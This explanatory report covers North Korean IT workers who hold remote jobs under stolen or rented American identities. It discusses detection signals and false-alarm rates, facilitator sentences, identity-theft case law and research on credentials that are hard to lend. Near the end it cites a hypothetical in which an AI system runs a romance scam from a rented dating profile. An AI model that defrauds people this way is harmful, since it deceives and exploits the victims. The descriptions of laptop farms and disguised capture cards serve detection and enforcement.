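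Interviewers and colleagues can observe the person. Nisos suspected that one applicant was reading out AI-generated answers, so its interviewer asked how "Hurricane George", a name taken from a 1998 storm, had affected the applicant's home in Florida. The applicant reported only "minor rain and wind". A tracking link then traced the applicant's connection to a VPN service popular in China. The answer about the storm is stronger evidence than a glance at a second screen or a delay before speaking, which could come from nerves, a poor connection or working in a second language.

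Payroll staff can compare employees' bank details. In July 2025, the FBI advised employers to look for employees who have matching bank information or change accounts often. However, married colleagues may share an account, and anyone can change banks. Neither sign would appear if wages were paid into the lender's own account.

The work itself may vary in style or quality if several people share the job, or it may fall well below the standard of the interview. A manager might notice this before the security department does. But an honest new employee can interview well and then struggle with an unfamiliar system, and code written with AI tools reveals less about its author than code written by hand.

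### Three developers at an invented company

Security researchers Eldritch and García got an unusually close view of these signals by hiring suspected North Korean workers. In *Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2*, published in August 2026, they describe inventing a cryptocurrency start-up and posing as its chief executive and team lead. A recruiter who was looking for facilitators on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, introduced the first developer. That developer recommended a second, who recommended a third.

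The company asked each man for an identity document, an address and bank details. The first claimed to live in Texas but sent a California driving licence and details of a New York bank account. Data stored in the licence image showed that Google's Gemini AI model had processed it. The second man's licence was forged, but it matched the Texas city where he claimed to live, and he supplied a valid Social Security number. The third sent an apparently genuine photograph of a New York licence, but in someone else's name. Comparing each man's papers would have been enough to raise doubts about the first and third.

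The researchers then gave the men virtual desktops, computers controlled over the internet, that recorded what they did. On the first day, the men collected details about the machines and checked their apparent locations. The first developer installed a remote desktop program and synchronised his own Google account with the company's machine, which exposed his stored information. The researchers also found that the workers shared one-time login codes through a website, so a correct code did not show that the same person was using the account each time.

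The workers connected through a VPN and three servers that the researchers believe North Koreans ran. Security databases already had substantial information about one server but very little about the other two. A company that relied on a list of known addresses might have missed most of these servers.

During the working day, the men relied heavily on ChatGPT to answer basic questions and complete assignments. The second developer also seemed to depend on live translation. In one daily meeting, he appeared to panic as his turn to speak approached, and the researchers concluded that the translation tool had probably failed.

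Eldritch and García observed only three developers, who came through one chain of recommendations, and deliberately disrupted their work with network failures and disappearing cursors. They did not hire honest developers for comparison, so the study can't show how often an ordinary employee would do the same things, such as asking ChatGPT basic questions, which many people do.

The study's evidence also applies more to stolen and forged identities than to rented ones. García, in his role as team lead, had offered to lend the workers his brother's identity document, but they didn't need it. A real lender's documents might have removed the inconsistencies in the paperwork, but the remote desktop program, the shared codes and the dependence on translation would probably have remained.

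### CrowdStrike's monitoring

Unlike a single employer, a security company can compare devices at many clients. CrowdStrike (2026) tracks North Korean workers under the name Famous Chollima. According to Otto, the company reported in October that since May these workers had been changing the identifiers computers use to recognise hardware, so that a video capture card appeared to be a webcam.

A capture card feeds video from another machine into a computer. If the card appears as a webcam, an employer checking the list of connected hardware has little reason to question it. But the workers reused the same disguised card across several jobs, which could help an investigator with access to those employers' records link the jobs. The card's identifier would need to be distinctive, since thousands of honest people own the same model of webcam.

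CrowdStrike finds one or two suspected cases a day, according to Fox News' *North Korea’s fake IT worker scheme takes dangerous turn* (2026). An earlier CrowdStrike page, *Have you unknowingly hired a North Korean (DPRK) operative?*, reports that the firm had alerted more than 200 companies by December 2024. These figures don't show whether the problem has grown, because the first is for suspected cases and the second is for companies that had hired someone.

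Readers can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many employees CrowdStrike monitors and how many suspicions turned out to be wrong. CrowdStrike sells monitoring, so it benefits when employers think the threat is common.

Quickly finding a worker who uses a rented identity may prevent malware attacks as well as lost wages. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Fox News that his company had seen workers at especially valuable targets hand over their access to teams that use malware. He did not say whether those teams had obtained sensitive information.

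### "Identity in depth"

The FBI wrote in October 2026 that companies can't reliably identify North Korean workers from a single indicator, because the workers' methods vary and much of their behaviour resembles legitimate remote work. It recommended "identity in depth", an approach modelled on layered defence in computer security. Under this approach, employers combine different ways of detecting fraud, limit what each person can access, and keep verifying identity throughout employment. Several weak signals about the same person can then justify a closer look, even if none would alone.

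To check an employee's details against each other, departments have to share what they know. Human resources has the employee's address, payroll has the bank details, IT can see where the laptop connects, and the manager knows who turns up to meetings. Vong's employer compared its two screenshots only after it had fired him.

Limiting access reduces the damage when detection fails. The FBI's 2025 guidance advises employers to withhold all system access from a new employee until the background check is complete. Chukwu recommends minimizing access until onboarding is complete, and repeating the identity check if an employee's address, payment arrangements, equipment location or access needs change.

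Lists of banned names are a poor way to detect rented identities. The FBI warns that they can be unreliable, block qualified applicants and harm victims of identity theft. A North Korean team can switch to another name, while the person whose name it stole may keep losing jobs. The name of someone who willingly lends their identity won't be on a list until someone discovers the arrangement.

The FBI warns that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of false positives. It advises companies to review each case properly and adjust their methods based on the results. Chukwu advises employers to avoid unnecessary location tracking, webcam or microphone monitoring, and searches of personal devices. Signs of a deepfake or unusual network activity are not proof of fraud and should lead to further checks.

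### How often an alarm is right

Even a good signal produces mostly false alarms when impostors are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 remote workers are using someone else's name, and a signal appears for 90% of these impostors and 2% of honest workers. It flags 90 impostors and 1,998 honest workers, so only about 4% of the people it flags are impostors.

The same calculation is easier to extend using odds:

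**odds after the signal = odds before × (*p* / *q*)**

Here *p* is the share of impostors who show the signal and *q* is the share of honest staff who do. The starting odds are 1 to 999, and each signal multiplies them by 0.90/0.02, or 45. One signal gives odds of 45 to 999. A second signal of the same quality gives 2,025 to 999, or a probability of about 67%, provided the two signals are independent within each group, meaning that honest staff who show the first are no more likely to show the second, and likewise for impostors.

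| Who gets flagged | Impostors | Honest staff | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with the first signal | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Anyone with both signals, if independent | 81 | 40 | 67% |
| Anyone with both signals, if half of the honest staff with the first also have the second | 81 | 999 | 7.5% |
| Anyone with either signal, if independent | 99 | 3,956 | 2% |

Requiring both signals misses 19 impostors instead of 10, but it flags far fewer honest people. If each review takes an hour, checking everyone with the first signal would take about 2,090 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, while checking only those with both would take about 120 hours.

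The third row shows how much of this benefit depends on the signals being independent. One VPN can cause both an unfamiliar internet address and a location far from the employee's home. If these two signals always appeared together, the second would add no information and the figure would stay at 4%. Signals from different departments can also share a cause. An honest employee who moves house may change address, internet provider and bank in the same month.

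Someone who willingly lends their identity can provide the right face, the right address and a bank account in the right name, which removes several warning signs at once. If each signal appeared for only 30% of renters with such help, requiring two independent signals would catch 9 out of 100 of them and still flag 40 honest people, so only about 18% of the alarms would be correct.

These figures also depend on the assumed share of impostors among remote employees, for which nobody has published a reliable estimate. If one in 100 people were an impostor, as might be true among applicants for a particular kind of remote job, about 31% of those flagged by the first signal would be impostors, instead of 4%. The same signal is therefore more likely to be right where an employer has good reason to expect fraud.

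Repeating a check also creates more chances for a false alarm. If an honest employee has a 2% chance of triggering one each month, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 22%. Automatically dismissing an employee after one alarm would be a serious mistake, while a short video call with the manager would do the employee much less harm.

### Which checks still work when the lender helps

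Many recommended checks make it harder to use a stolen identity but can still fail when the owner cooperates.

| Check | Stolen identity | Rented identity with a willing lender |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated face check | Can expose the thief if the real owner's face is on file | Passes if the lender is available |
| Collecting equipment in person | Requires someone who resembles the identity document to appear | Passes if the lender collects it |
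| Delivery only to the address on the identity document | Can expose a request to send the laptop elsewhere | Passes if the lender lives there |
| Device-change alert | Can reveal that someone has moved the account to another device | Misses someone controlling the original device remotely |
| Comparing faces across interviews and meetings | Can reveal that different people appeared | Reveals a swap, but passes if the lender always appears |

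In 2025 the FBI advised employers to send equipment only to the address on an employee's identity document. An employer following this advice would have had reason to question "Thomas H.", who had a California licence and a New Jersey delivery address. The advice would not have helped with Travis, who received laptops at his own home. Having to collect a laptop from an office would be more inconvenient for a lender like him, but he had already gone to drug tests in person.

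Comparing faces is more likely to work when the lender can't do the job, because the worker may need to appear in technical meetings while the lender appears for identity checks, as happened with Vong. A manager could make an unscheduled video call and ask the enrolled person to explain a recent code change. Chukwu similarly recommends asking applicants to explain or modify technical work live, and treats identity and competence as separate checks. Doing both checks in the same call makes it harder for two people to split them, though AI can help someone answer technical questions they don't understand, as the Nisos interview showed.

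Face checks at unpredictable times can also burden a willing lender. If checks are independent and the lender is available for 95% of them, the chance of missing at least one of 20 is about 64%. But an honest worker who fails 1% of checks because of poor lighting or a software error has an 18% chance of failing at least one over the same number of checks. More frequent checks therefore catch more unavailable lenders but also inconvenience more honest workers.

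### Continuing checks on gig platforms

Uber's *Strengthening our processes to verify driver and courier identity in the US* (2025) describes a system combining several of these signals. Drivers and couriers must take a selfie at unpredictable times, such as when they go online or between trips. Uber compares the selfie with their verified profile photo and temporarily blocks the account if the faces don't match. Using several devices on one account can trigger more frequent selfie checks, and if a customer reports account sharing, the worker must verify their identity again. Trained staff review suspected fraud before Uber acts on the account. In 2025 the company also asked all active US drivers and couriers to reverify their identity.

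Uber warns drivers that they may lose access if they let someone else take a selfie on their account or submit a photograph of a photograph. The 2025 announcement doesn't include how many people failed selfie checks, how many accounts Uber closed as a result, or how many closures it later reversed. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell how well the checks work. The number of closed accounts alone would not be enough, because it would include honest workers and leave out lenders who passed.

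Surveys of Paris couriers found that account renting remained common despite face checks. This is the best available evidence from outside the platforms on how well the checks work, but it can't measure their effect, because renting might have been even more common without them.

Workers and platforms may also disagree about what a failed check means. Biometric Update's *UK delivery apps increase face verification checks as widespread account sharing alleged* describes how Uber Eats removed Edrissa Manjang, a courier, in April 2021 after he could not complete several face checks. Uber Eats claimed he had repeatedly shared his account, while Manjang argued the face-recognition system was discriminatory. Either problem could cause a failed match, so the platform needs other evidence to determine which one did.

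Document checks, like face checks, can be wrong. *Uber deactivation blunder* (Knowles and Green, 2026) reports that a Chicago-area driver, a single mother, lost income after Uber closed her account because her temporary licence had been wrongly marked as fraudulent. Uber said AI was not responsible.

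## What facilitators are charged with and how they are punished

A driver who shares an Uber account risks losing it, but someone who helps an overseas worker deceive an employer risks prison. By May 2026, US courts had sentenced at least ten facilitators in the North Korean cases, including four who had lent their own names.

### The sentences so far

| Facilitator | Role | Convicted of | Identities | Sentence | Forfeiture | Date |
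|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | Host, moved wages | Wire fraud conspiracy, aggravated identity theft, money-laundering conspiracy | Stolen | 102 months | $284,556, plus a judgment of $176,850 | July 2025 |
| Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong | Lender | Wire fraud conspiracy | His own | 15 months | None mentioned | December 2025 |
| Oleksandr Didenko | Account broker | Wire fraud conspiracy, aggravated identity theft | Stolen, according to prosecutors at sentencing | 60 months | More than $1.4 million | February 2026 |
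| Alexander Travis | Lender and host | Wire fraud conspiracy | His own | 12 months | $193,265 | March 2026 |
| Jason Salazar | Lender and host | Wire fraud conspiracy | His own | 3 years' probation, $2,000 fine | $409,876 | March 2026 |
| Audricus Phagnasay | Lender and host | Wire fraud conspiracy | His own | 3 years' probation, $2,000 fine | $681,926 | March 2026 |
| Kejia Wang | Manager of hosts | Conspiracies to commit wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft | Stolen | 108 months | $600,000 between the two Wangs | April 2026 |
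| Zhenxing Wang | Host, ran a shell company | Conspiracies to commit wire fraud and money laundering | Stolen | 92 months | See Kejia Wang | April 2026 |
| Matthew Knoot | Host | Not named in the sentencing announcement | Stolen | 18 months | $15,100 | May 2026 |
| Erick Prince | Host, supplied workers | Wire fraud conspiracy | False and stolen | 18 months | $89,000 | May 2026 |

The Justice Department announced the forfeitures for Salazar and Phagnasay but not the rest of their sentences, which CyberScoop reported in *Trio sentenced for facilitating North Korean IT worker scheme from their homes*. CyberScoop also reported Prince's offence, in *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*.

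The table is probably complete for American hosts up to May 2026. That month, the Justice Department described Knoot and Prince as the seventh and eighth US-based "laptop farmers" sentenced in five months. The table also lists eight, excluding Chapman, who was sentenced earlier, and Didenko, who is Ukrainian.

John Kurrle, a 62-year-old Virginian who held a top secret security clearance, pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy on 28 October 2026, according to Potomac Local News' *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (2026). Prosecutors say he let foreigners apply for jobs using his identity and a third person's, and that the applications led to nine job offers. He faces up to 20 years in prison at his sentencing in January.

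The four lenders in the table received an average of less than seven months in prison, and the other six about 66 months. This gap may reflect the size of the schemes rather than leniency toward people who lend their own names, because the largest schemes all relied on stolen identities. The difference is much smaller between cases of similar size. Vong's employers paid more than $970,000 and he got 15 months, while Prince got 18 months for his part in a scheme that brought in about $943,000. Travis got 12 months in a case involving $193,265 in wages. Knoot got 18 months in a case involving more than $250,000 in wages, and he had also lied to investigators and destroyed evidence.

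Salazar and Phagnasay don't fit this pattern. Companies paid more in each of their names than in Travis's, yet neither went to prison. Travis received more than ten times what prosecutors traced to either of the others, and he was a serving soldier. The judge may have weighed both facts, but the department's announcement doesn't give his reasons.

Aggravated identity theft adds a mandatory two years to the sentence for the main crime. Without those 24 months, Didenko's sentence would have been 36 months and Chapman's 78.

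### What the courts take back

Forfeited money goes to the government, while restitution goes to victims. People who lend their names can be ordered to forfeit far more than they were paid. The Record reported that the three Georgia defendants had to forfeit what workers had earned under the defendants' names, most of which had gone overseas. Prosecutors say Phagnasay received at least $3,450, and he was ordered to forfeit almost 200 times that.

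Courts ordered much smaller payments from some of the hosts who worked with stolen names. Knoot and Prince had to forfeit only what the workers had paid them. Chapman had to forfeit money owed to the North Koreans and pay a judgment that, according to Fortune (2025), equalled what she had charged them, but the two sums total only about $461,000, less than 3% of the wages in her case.

The most likely explanation is that the Georgia wages went into bank accounts in the lenders' names. In *Honeycutt v. United States* (2017), a drug case, the Supreme Court refused to make a defendant forfeit money that only his co-conspirator had obtained. Appeals courts disagree about whether the same limit applies to fraud. Even if it does, a lender whose own account received the salary will struggle to argue that he never obtained it. Practice varies, though, since the Justice Department mentioned no forfeiture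 when it announced Vong's sentence.

Victims recover very little. The court ordered Kejia Wang to pay $29,236 in restitution, about 1% of the losses that prosecutors attributed to the scheme. Knoot's $15,100 is about 3% of what his four victims spent on audits and repairs. The government also may not collect everything a court orders. When the Justice Department announced the Wangs' sentences, it said the government had already received $400,000 of their $600,000, but a lender who earned a few thousand dollars may never be able to repay several hundred thousand.

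### What a facilitator has to have known

All nine facilitators whose offences appear in the table pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy. The crime is agreeing with someone else to get money by lying about something important, using electronic communications that cross state or national borders. The facilitator must know that the plan is dishonest and intend to help it succeed. Prosecutors don't have to show that the facilitator knew everyone involved or where the money would end up.

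The Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that getting a contract through an important lie can be fraud even if the defendant did not mean to cause a financial loss. The case concerned contractors who had won painting work in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. A company that hires a developer because of a lie about who will do the work can therefore be a victim even if, as a facilitator might argue, it got the software it paid for.

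Prosecutors did not need to prove that these facilitators knew about North Korea. They described the overseas workers in the Georgia case, and Vong's contact in Shenyang, only as "likely" North Korean. The Justice Department went no further about Vong's knowledge than saying he knew his contact was in China, next to North Korea. Prince knew that his workers were abroad and using false or stolen identities, which was enough for fraud whatever their nationality.

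The evidence against Kejia Wang was stronger. He travelled to Shenyang and Dandong in 2023 to discuss the scheme with partners, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean. None of his three offences requires that knowledge, but it makes it much harder for him to say he misunderstood the scheme.

The FBI wrote in October 2026 that North Korean workers rely on "witting and unwitting Americans", and told the public that services such as appearing in interviews and hosting devices are illegal. However, a helper who honestly believes the arrangement is legitimate lacks the intent that fraud requires. This might apply to a host who thinks he is storing equipment for a foreign company, but it does not apply to a lender who shows an employer his passport for a job he does not intend to do, even if a recruiter has assured him that this is legal, as Vong's did.

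Refusing to ask questions is not a safe defence, because courts can treat someone as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), and criminal courts also use it. It is relevant to facilitators because North Korean teams look for people who will do as they are told without asking why.

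To be guilty of money laundering, a facilitator must generally know that the money came from some kind of serious crime, though not necessarily which one, and must move it to hide its origin or to keep the scheme going. Chapman and the two Wangs, who moved wages for many workers, were convicted of conspiring to launder money. The four lenders were not, although wages passed through accounts in their names.

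Violating sanctions is the only offence that depends on the workers being North Korean. The main statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, makes it a crime to break sanctions "willfully", which courts generally take to mean knowing that the conduct was unlawful. In practice, prosecutors would need evidence that the facilitator knew, or deliberately avoided learning, that the workers were North Korean. The maximum sentence is 20 years, the same as for wire fraud, so prosecutors have little reason to take on the extra burden of proof. None of the convictions in the table is for a sanctions violation. In Prince's case, the January 2025 indictment charged only the two North Koreans with violating sanctions.

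Civil penalties for breaking sanctions don't depend on intent, so the government could in principle fine an employer that was deceived into hiring North Koreans. Baker McKenzie warns that a company may be liable even if it employed them unwittingly. To convict the person who deceived the employer, the government would have to prove much more.

### Is it identity theft if the owner agrees?

A person commits aggravated identity theft by knowingly using, possessing or transferring another person's identification "without lawful authority" during certain other crimes, including wire fraud. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must know the identification belongs to a real person.

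A renter who works under a lender's name is using another person's identification, and so is a broker who passes on the lender's details. A lender who shows his own passport is not, though he could in theory be guilty of helping them. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether using someone's identification with their consent is identity theft.

Most courts that have considered whether consent is a defence have held that it isn't. *United States v. Otuya* (2013), from the Fourth Circuit, is the case closest to account rental. Otuya was part of a group that deposited stolen cheques in college students' bank accounts, and he argued that one of the account holders had given him permission. The court replied that nobody has lawful authority to let someone else use their identity for a crime. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in *United States v. Osuna-Alvarez* (2015), in which a man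 had presented his twin brother's passport at the border and said his brother had agreed.

The Seventh Circuit took the opposite view in *United States v. Spears* (2013). Spears had sold a woman a counterfeit gun permit in her own name. The court decided that "another person" in the statute means someone who did not consent, partly because the offence is called identity theft and nobody had stolen anything from her. Someone who rents an identity with its owner's consent would therefore have a good defence in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, but a poor one in Maryland and Virginia, where Vong and Kurrle lived, or in California.

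*Dubin v. United States* (2023) narrowed the offence but did not settle this disagreement. David Dubin's company overcharged Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, by exaggerating the qualifications of the employee who tested a patient. The bill included the patient's identification number, so prosecutors also charged him with aggravated identity theft. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction on that charge because the lie was about how the company provided the service. The misuse of someone's identity has to be at the "crux" of the crime, and in fraud cases that usually means a lie about who is involved.

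Renting an identity seems to meet that test easily, because the central lie is about who is doing the job. *Dubin* would help a facilitator more if a name had appeared only incidentally, for example on a parcel label. But the Court also relied on the ordinary meaning of "identity theft", which gives defence lawyers a new reason to argue that borrowing an identity isn't theft. *Otuya* and *Osuna-Alvarez* both predate *Dubin*, so they may not settle the question.

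For a lender, the dispute over consent is mostly about two extra years in prison. Winning it would not undo a conviction for wire fraud conspiracy, because the victim of that crime is the employer, who did not consent. Prosecutors convicted all four lenders without having to argue about consent. The outcome matters more to brokers, who might claim that everyone whose identity they supplied had agreed to it. Didenko pleaded guilty to aggravated identity theft, the Justice Department announced, so no court had to decide how many of his 871 identities were used with their owners' consent.

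### The wider campaign

Many of these prosecutions belong to the DPRK RevGen: Domestic Enabler Initiative, which the Justice Department's National Security Division and two FBI divisions launched in March 2024 to find and close laptop farms and prosecute the people who host them. The initiative expanded an existing effort, since investigators had already searched Chapman's and Knoot's homes in 2023.

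Prosecution concentrates on Americans partly because the government can arrest them. All eight of Zhenxing Wang's co-defendants were still at large in April 2026, when the State Department offered up to $5 million for information about them and a suspected IT worker. In the Ohio case, the Justice Department (2026) announced two arrests, both of Americans. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, lists the charges against the two, Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena, as wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft. The department did not explain why it had not charged Trey Nolte, although much of the indictment is about him.

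The Treasury Department can act against people abroad without arresting them. Its sanctions block any property they have in the United States and generally prohibit Americans from dealing with them. On 12 March 2026 the department sanctioned six people and two entities over the IT worker schemes, and on 28 October it added another ten people and one entity.

Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, describes how the March and October sanctions are connected. The Treasury sanctioned Amnokgang, a North Korean company, in March and Vitold Obertas, a Russian, in October. It accuses Obertas of laundering at least $3.5 million in cryptocurrency for Amnokgang since January 2025. If the accusation is correct, either he was still useful to the company for up to seven months after it was sanctioned, or the Treasury took that long to sanction him. Another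 person sanctioned in October leads a group of North Korean workers in Russia and makes sure they meet their earnings targets.

Sanctions of this kind make it harder to get money to North Korea, but they have little direct effect on someone hosting laptops at home in California. They could later make it easier to prosecute Americans who knowingly deal with a sanctioned company for breaking sanctions.

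Seol reported in August 2026 that Young Kim, who chairs the House subcommittee on East Asia and the Pacific, and Ami Bera, its senior Democrat, had introduced a bill to stop North Korean IT workers from getting remote jobs under false identities. Prosecutors can already charge lenders and hosts with offences whose maximum sentences are far above any a court has imposed, so raising those maximums would change little. New duties for employers or platforms might have more effect.

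### Do the sentences deter anyone?

Nine of the ten sentences in the table came between December 2025 and May 2026. In October 2026, the FBI reported that North Korean workers were relying more on American helpers and paying them for a wider range of services. We would expect this change if enforcement were having some effect, so it doesn't show that punishment has failed. The FBI notes that the workers are hiring more facilitators partly to get around law enforcement. Their smaller laptop farms also limit what one search can remove.

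The FBI's report also reflects how hard the workers are recruiting, so recruitment could grow even if a larger share of people refuse. Deterrence would show up in how many people refuse or how much they want to be paid, but nobody has published either figure. We also don't know how many people would have agreed if Chapman and the others had gone free.

There are still good reasons to doubt that the deterrent is strong. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist, concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the chance of being caught discourages crime more than the length of the sentence does. By October 2026, agents had searched or taken other action at about 70 known or suspected laptop farms since late 2024, and courts had sentenced nine facilitators based in the United States. These figures don't give a conviction rate, because some of the homes may not have been farms and many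 investigations are unfinished. But a prospective host could reasonably think that even a search might not lead to prison. Punishment is also slow. The sentences in the Georgia scheme came more than three years after it ended in November 2022.

The financial penalties are a stronger deterrent for some facilitators than for others. A lender who keeps a share *s* of the wages, and must forfeit all of them if caught, loses money on average once the chance of being caught and made to pay is greater than *s*. Based on the payments that prosecutors traced, this break-even chance was about 0.5% for Phagnasay, 1% for Salazar and 27% for Travis. Prince had to forfeit only his fee, so the order alone could never leave him worse off than if he had refused, and any further deterrence had to come from prison. Knoot owed his fee twice, once in forfeiture and once in restitution, so his break-even chance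 was 50%.

These figures assume that the government collects everything, and they leave out prison, legal costs and lost work. They also assume that lenders know the rule, which is unlikely. The FBI's notice warns that people who help risk "law enforcement scrutiny", which understates what happened to Phagnasay. The size of his forfeiture order might be a stronger warning to someone short of money.

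Prosecutions can also disrupt the scheme without deterring anyone, because they remove hosts and devices. According to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*, researchers expect the disruption from the Texas raids to be short-lived. How quickly the workers recover depends largely on how easily they can find new hosts. If the sentences do deter people from hosting, the first sign should be that workers take longer to replace a lost host.

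## Whether a credential can be made hard to lend

Prosecutors usually reach lenders years after the lending began. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have worked on a different approach, designing digital credentials that their owners would not want to lend.

A digital credential is a signed statement, such as "this person is over 18", that its owner keeps on a phone or computer. To use it, the owner proves to a website that they have its secret key. As with a password, this does not show that the user is the person who enrolled, so an owner can lend the credential by sharing the key or the device that holds it.

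Privacy makes lending harder to prevent. Someone with an anonymous credential can prove a single fact without giving a name, and websites can't link one visit to another. *LinkDID* (2023), a proposed identity scheme, describes anonymity and non-transferability as "fundamentally in conflict", because it is hard to notice an unauthorised transfer when nobody has to show who they are. LinkDID requires users to prove they know the private key behind a registered identifier. That stops a thief who has copied only the credential, but an owner can share the private key as well.

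### Making the owner share something valuable

Early anonymous credentials did little to discourage sharing. A subscriber to an online service, for example, could pass a credential to all their friends. In *Pseudonym Systems*, Lysyanskaya, Rivest and colleagues (1999) proposed tying each person's credentials to a master key that the person had strong reasons to protect, such as the key they used to sign legal and financial documents. An authority would check the master key when the person joined. Anyone who could use one of that person's credentials would in effect have the master key too, and could sign contracts in the owner's name.

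Tying a credential to the user's master key makes lending it dangerous but still possible. Lysyanskaya and colleagues wrote that they could not prevent a user from giving a friend the master key. They guaranteed only that nobody could lend the credential without also lending the key.

The master-key approach only works for people who have a suitable key. In 2001, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya proposed an alternative they called all-or-nothing non-transferability in *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation*. Their scheme uses encryption to link a person's secrets, so that anyone who has one can unlock the rest. Someone who lent a friend a library card would also be lending every other credential they held in the system. A designer can combine the two approaches, but a recent survey, *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025), describes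 forcing people to share a valuable secret as rather hard to implement in practice.

Both approaches rely on the owner's fear of what the renter might do. Suppose the shared secret gives access to something worth *V*, and the owner thinks there is a chance *p* that the renter will abuse it. Lending for a fee *f* is then worthwhile if

**f > pV**

An owner who sees a 10% chance of theft would want more than $500 to lend the credential if they had $5,000 in savings, but would accept anything above $20 if they had $200. The deterrent is therefore weakest for people with little to lose, such as the financially stressed Americans whom North Korean workers try to recruit.

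The owner can also avoid sharing the secret by using the credential to open an account and handing over only the account.

### Renting without trust

In *TEEvil*, Puddu, Lain and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2019) studied how people might rent out accounts without having to trust each other, which they called "identity lease". They were mainly worried about people selling votes in online elections and propagandists renting real people's social-media accounts, which the owners' friends are more likely to believe than fake ones.

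They set three requirements for a rental service that could work on a large scale. Fairness means that the owner gets paid and the renter gets what they paid for. Indistinguishability means that the platform can't tell the renter's actions from the owner's. Plausible deniability means that both sides can credibly deny having taken part.

Existing technology could not meet all three. Payment software needs proof that the renter received the agreed service, which the ordinary login on most platforms doesn't produce. A human middleman could check, but might cheat or identify the customers to the police.

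Puddu and colleagues found that a trusted execution environment could replace the middleman. This is a part of a processor that runs programs in isolation, so that even the computer's operator can't read or alter what happens inside. It can use an owner's login details without showing them to the renter, limit the renter to actions the owner has approved, and release the payment afterwards. Their prototype let a renter buy upvotes from other people's Reddit accounts. The owner and renter didn't have to trust each other, only the hardware's manufacturer.

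The same idea weakens deterrents that depend on a shared secret. If the renter can use a credential without learning the key, *p* falls towards zero and the owner has much less to fear. The researchers did not test this against anonymous credentials, but the same reasoning applies, because all-or-nothing sharing deters owners only if they have no way to give limited access.

Protected hardware would be much less useful for renting an identity to hold a job. A program can confirm that an upvote appeared, but it can't easily confirm that a developer did a month's work well enough to be paid, or make a lender pass on wages that arrive in the lender's own bank account. Lenders and renters would therefore still have most of the disputes they have today.

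The researchers considered several countermeasures and thought none of them easy to use.

| Countermeasure | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Look for unusual behaviour | Could reveal sudden changes, or many accounts acting together | Renters adapt, and the owner's normal activity surrounds the rented actions |
| Offer decoy accounts for rent | Renters pay for actions that have no effect | Renters can check public actions, though not secret votes |
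| Pay owners to confess | Gives lenders a reason to come forward | Other users may want payment too |
| Rent accounts and see which ones respond | Identifies the owners | Costs money, and fails where actions are anonymous |
| Monitor devices or internet traffic | Could link owners to the rental service | Requires mass surveillance, and probably cooperation between rival countries |

The decoys and sting operations look more practical than the paper's overall pessimism suggests, at least for a large platform. They can work without catching every lender, because renters who suspect that many of the accounts on offer are worthless will pay less for all of them.

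Some online voting systems use a similar idea, letting voters create fake credentials that look real so that a buyer can't tell whether a purchased vote will count. Puddu and colleagues found that this works only if the seller can't prove which credential is real. Registering voters in person could help, because the seller would have no electronic record of the registration to show the buyer.

### Devices and faces

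Designers can also store the key in a phone's hardware so that nobody can copy it. *SoK* (2024), a review of identity systems in which people hold their own credentials, describes a method that identifies a device by small manufacturing variations. Binding a credential to a device stops the owner from sending copies to other people but, as *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* points out, doesn't stop the owner from lending the device. In laptop farms, hosts have kept devices at home while people abroad used them. A credential could require several devices at once, which would make lending more of a nuisance.

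A face or fingerprint is harder to hand over. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* credits Adams with suggesting that an anonymous credential contain a biometric template, a digital description of a physical feature. *SoK* describes a scheme by Impagliazzo and More that ties credentials to biometrics while keeping the owner anonymous. Requiring the owner to match the template at every use works like employers' repeated face checks, which stop people who bought an account but not people who rent one from an owner who is available to pass the check.

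### One credential per person

A designer who can't prevent people from lending credentials can still limit how much lending each person can do. This is part of the reasoning behind personhood credentials, which are digital proofs that the holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed them mainly as a defence against people who use AI to run many fake accounts.

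The proposal has two basic guarantees. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and nobody can trace what the person does with it, even if issuers and websites work together. The issuer might be a government that checks passports or tax numbers. When the person signs up to a website, their device proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The device can also calculate a number from the credential and the website's identity. This number is always the same for that website, so the website can spot a second registration, but it is different for every other website.

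Adler and colleagues acknowledge that transfers are difficult to prevent. They would make credentials expire, or require regular checks that the original owner still has them. They also warn of "authentication farms", in which people use their credentials to verify accounts and then hand the accounts over. They expect these farms to appear if a website lets one person verify many accounts.

The limit caps the number of accounts that a renter can get from each lender. If a website accepts credentials from *m* issuers and allows *k* accounts for each credential, a renter with *n* lenders can have at most

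**n × m × k**

accounts. With three issuers and one account per credential, someone who wants 100 accounts has to find at least 34 people. Without a limit, one person might be enough. A website can also ban a credential after abuse, so the renter has to find a new lender instead of opening another account.

Adler and colleagues expect the limit to make credentials more expensive as well, because fewer would be for sale and an owner with only one gives up more by selling it. They add that if owners can easily cancel a lost or stolen credential and get a new one, buyers have less reason to pay, because they may soon lose control of the one they bought. But if replacement is too easy, the issuer will struggle to enforce the limit.

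Someone who needs only one account can still rent one. Adler and colleagues give the example of a person who hands a verified dating profile to an AI system that runs a romance scam. They argue that the scam would be less successful with one profile than with many. That is reasonable for scams that depend on volume, but the limit would do little to stop North Korean workers from taking jobs under rented identities, because each worker needs only one name to get hired.

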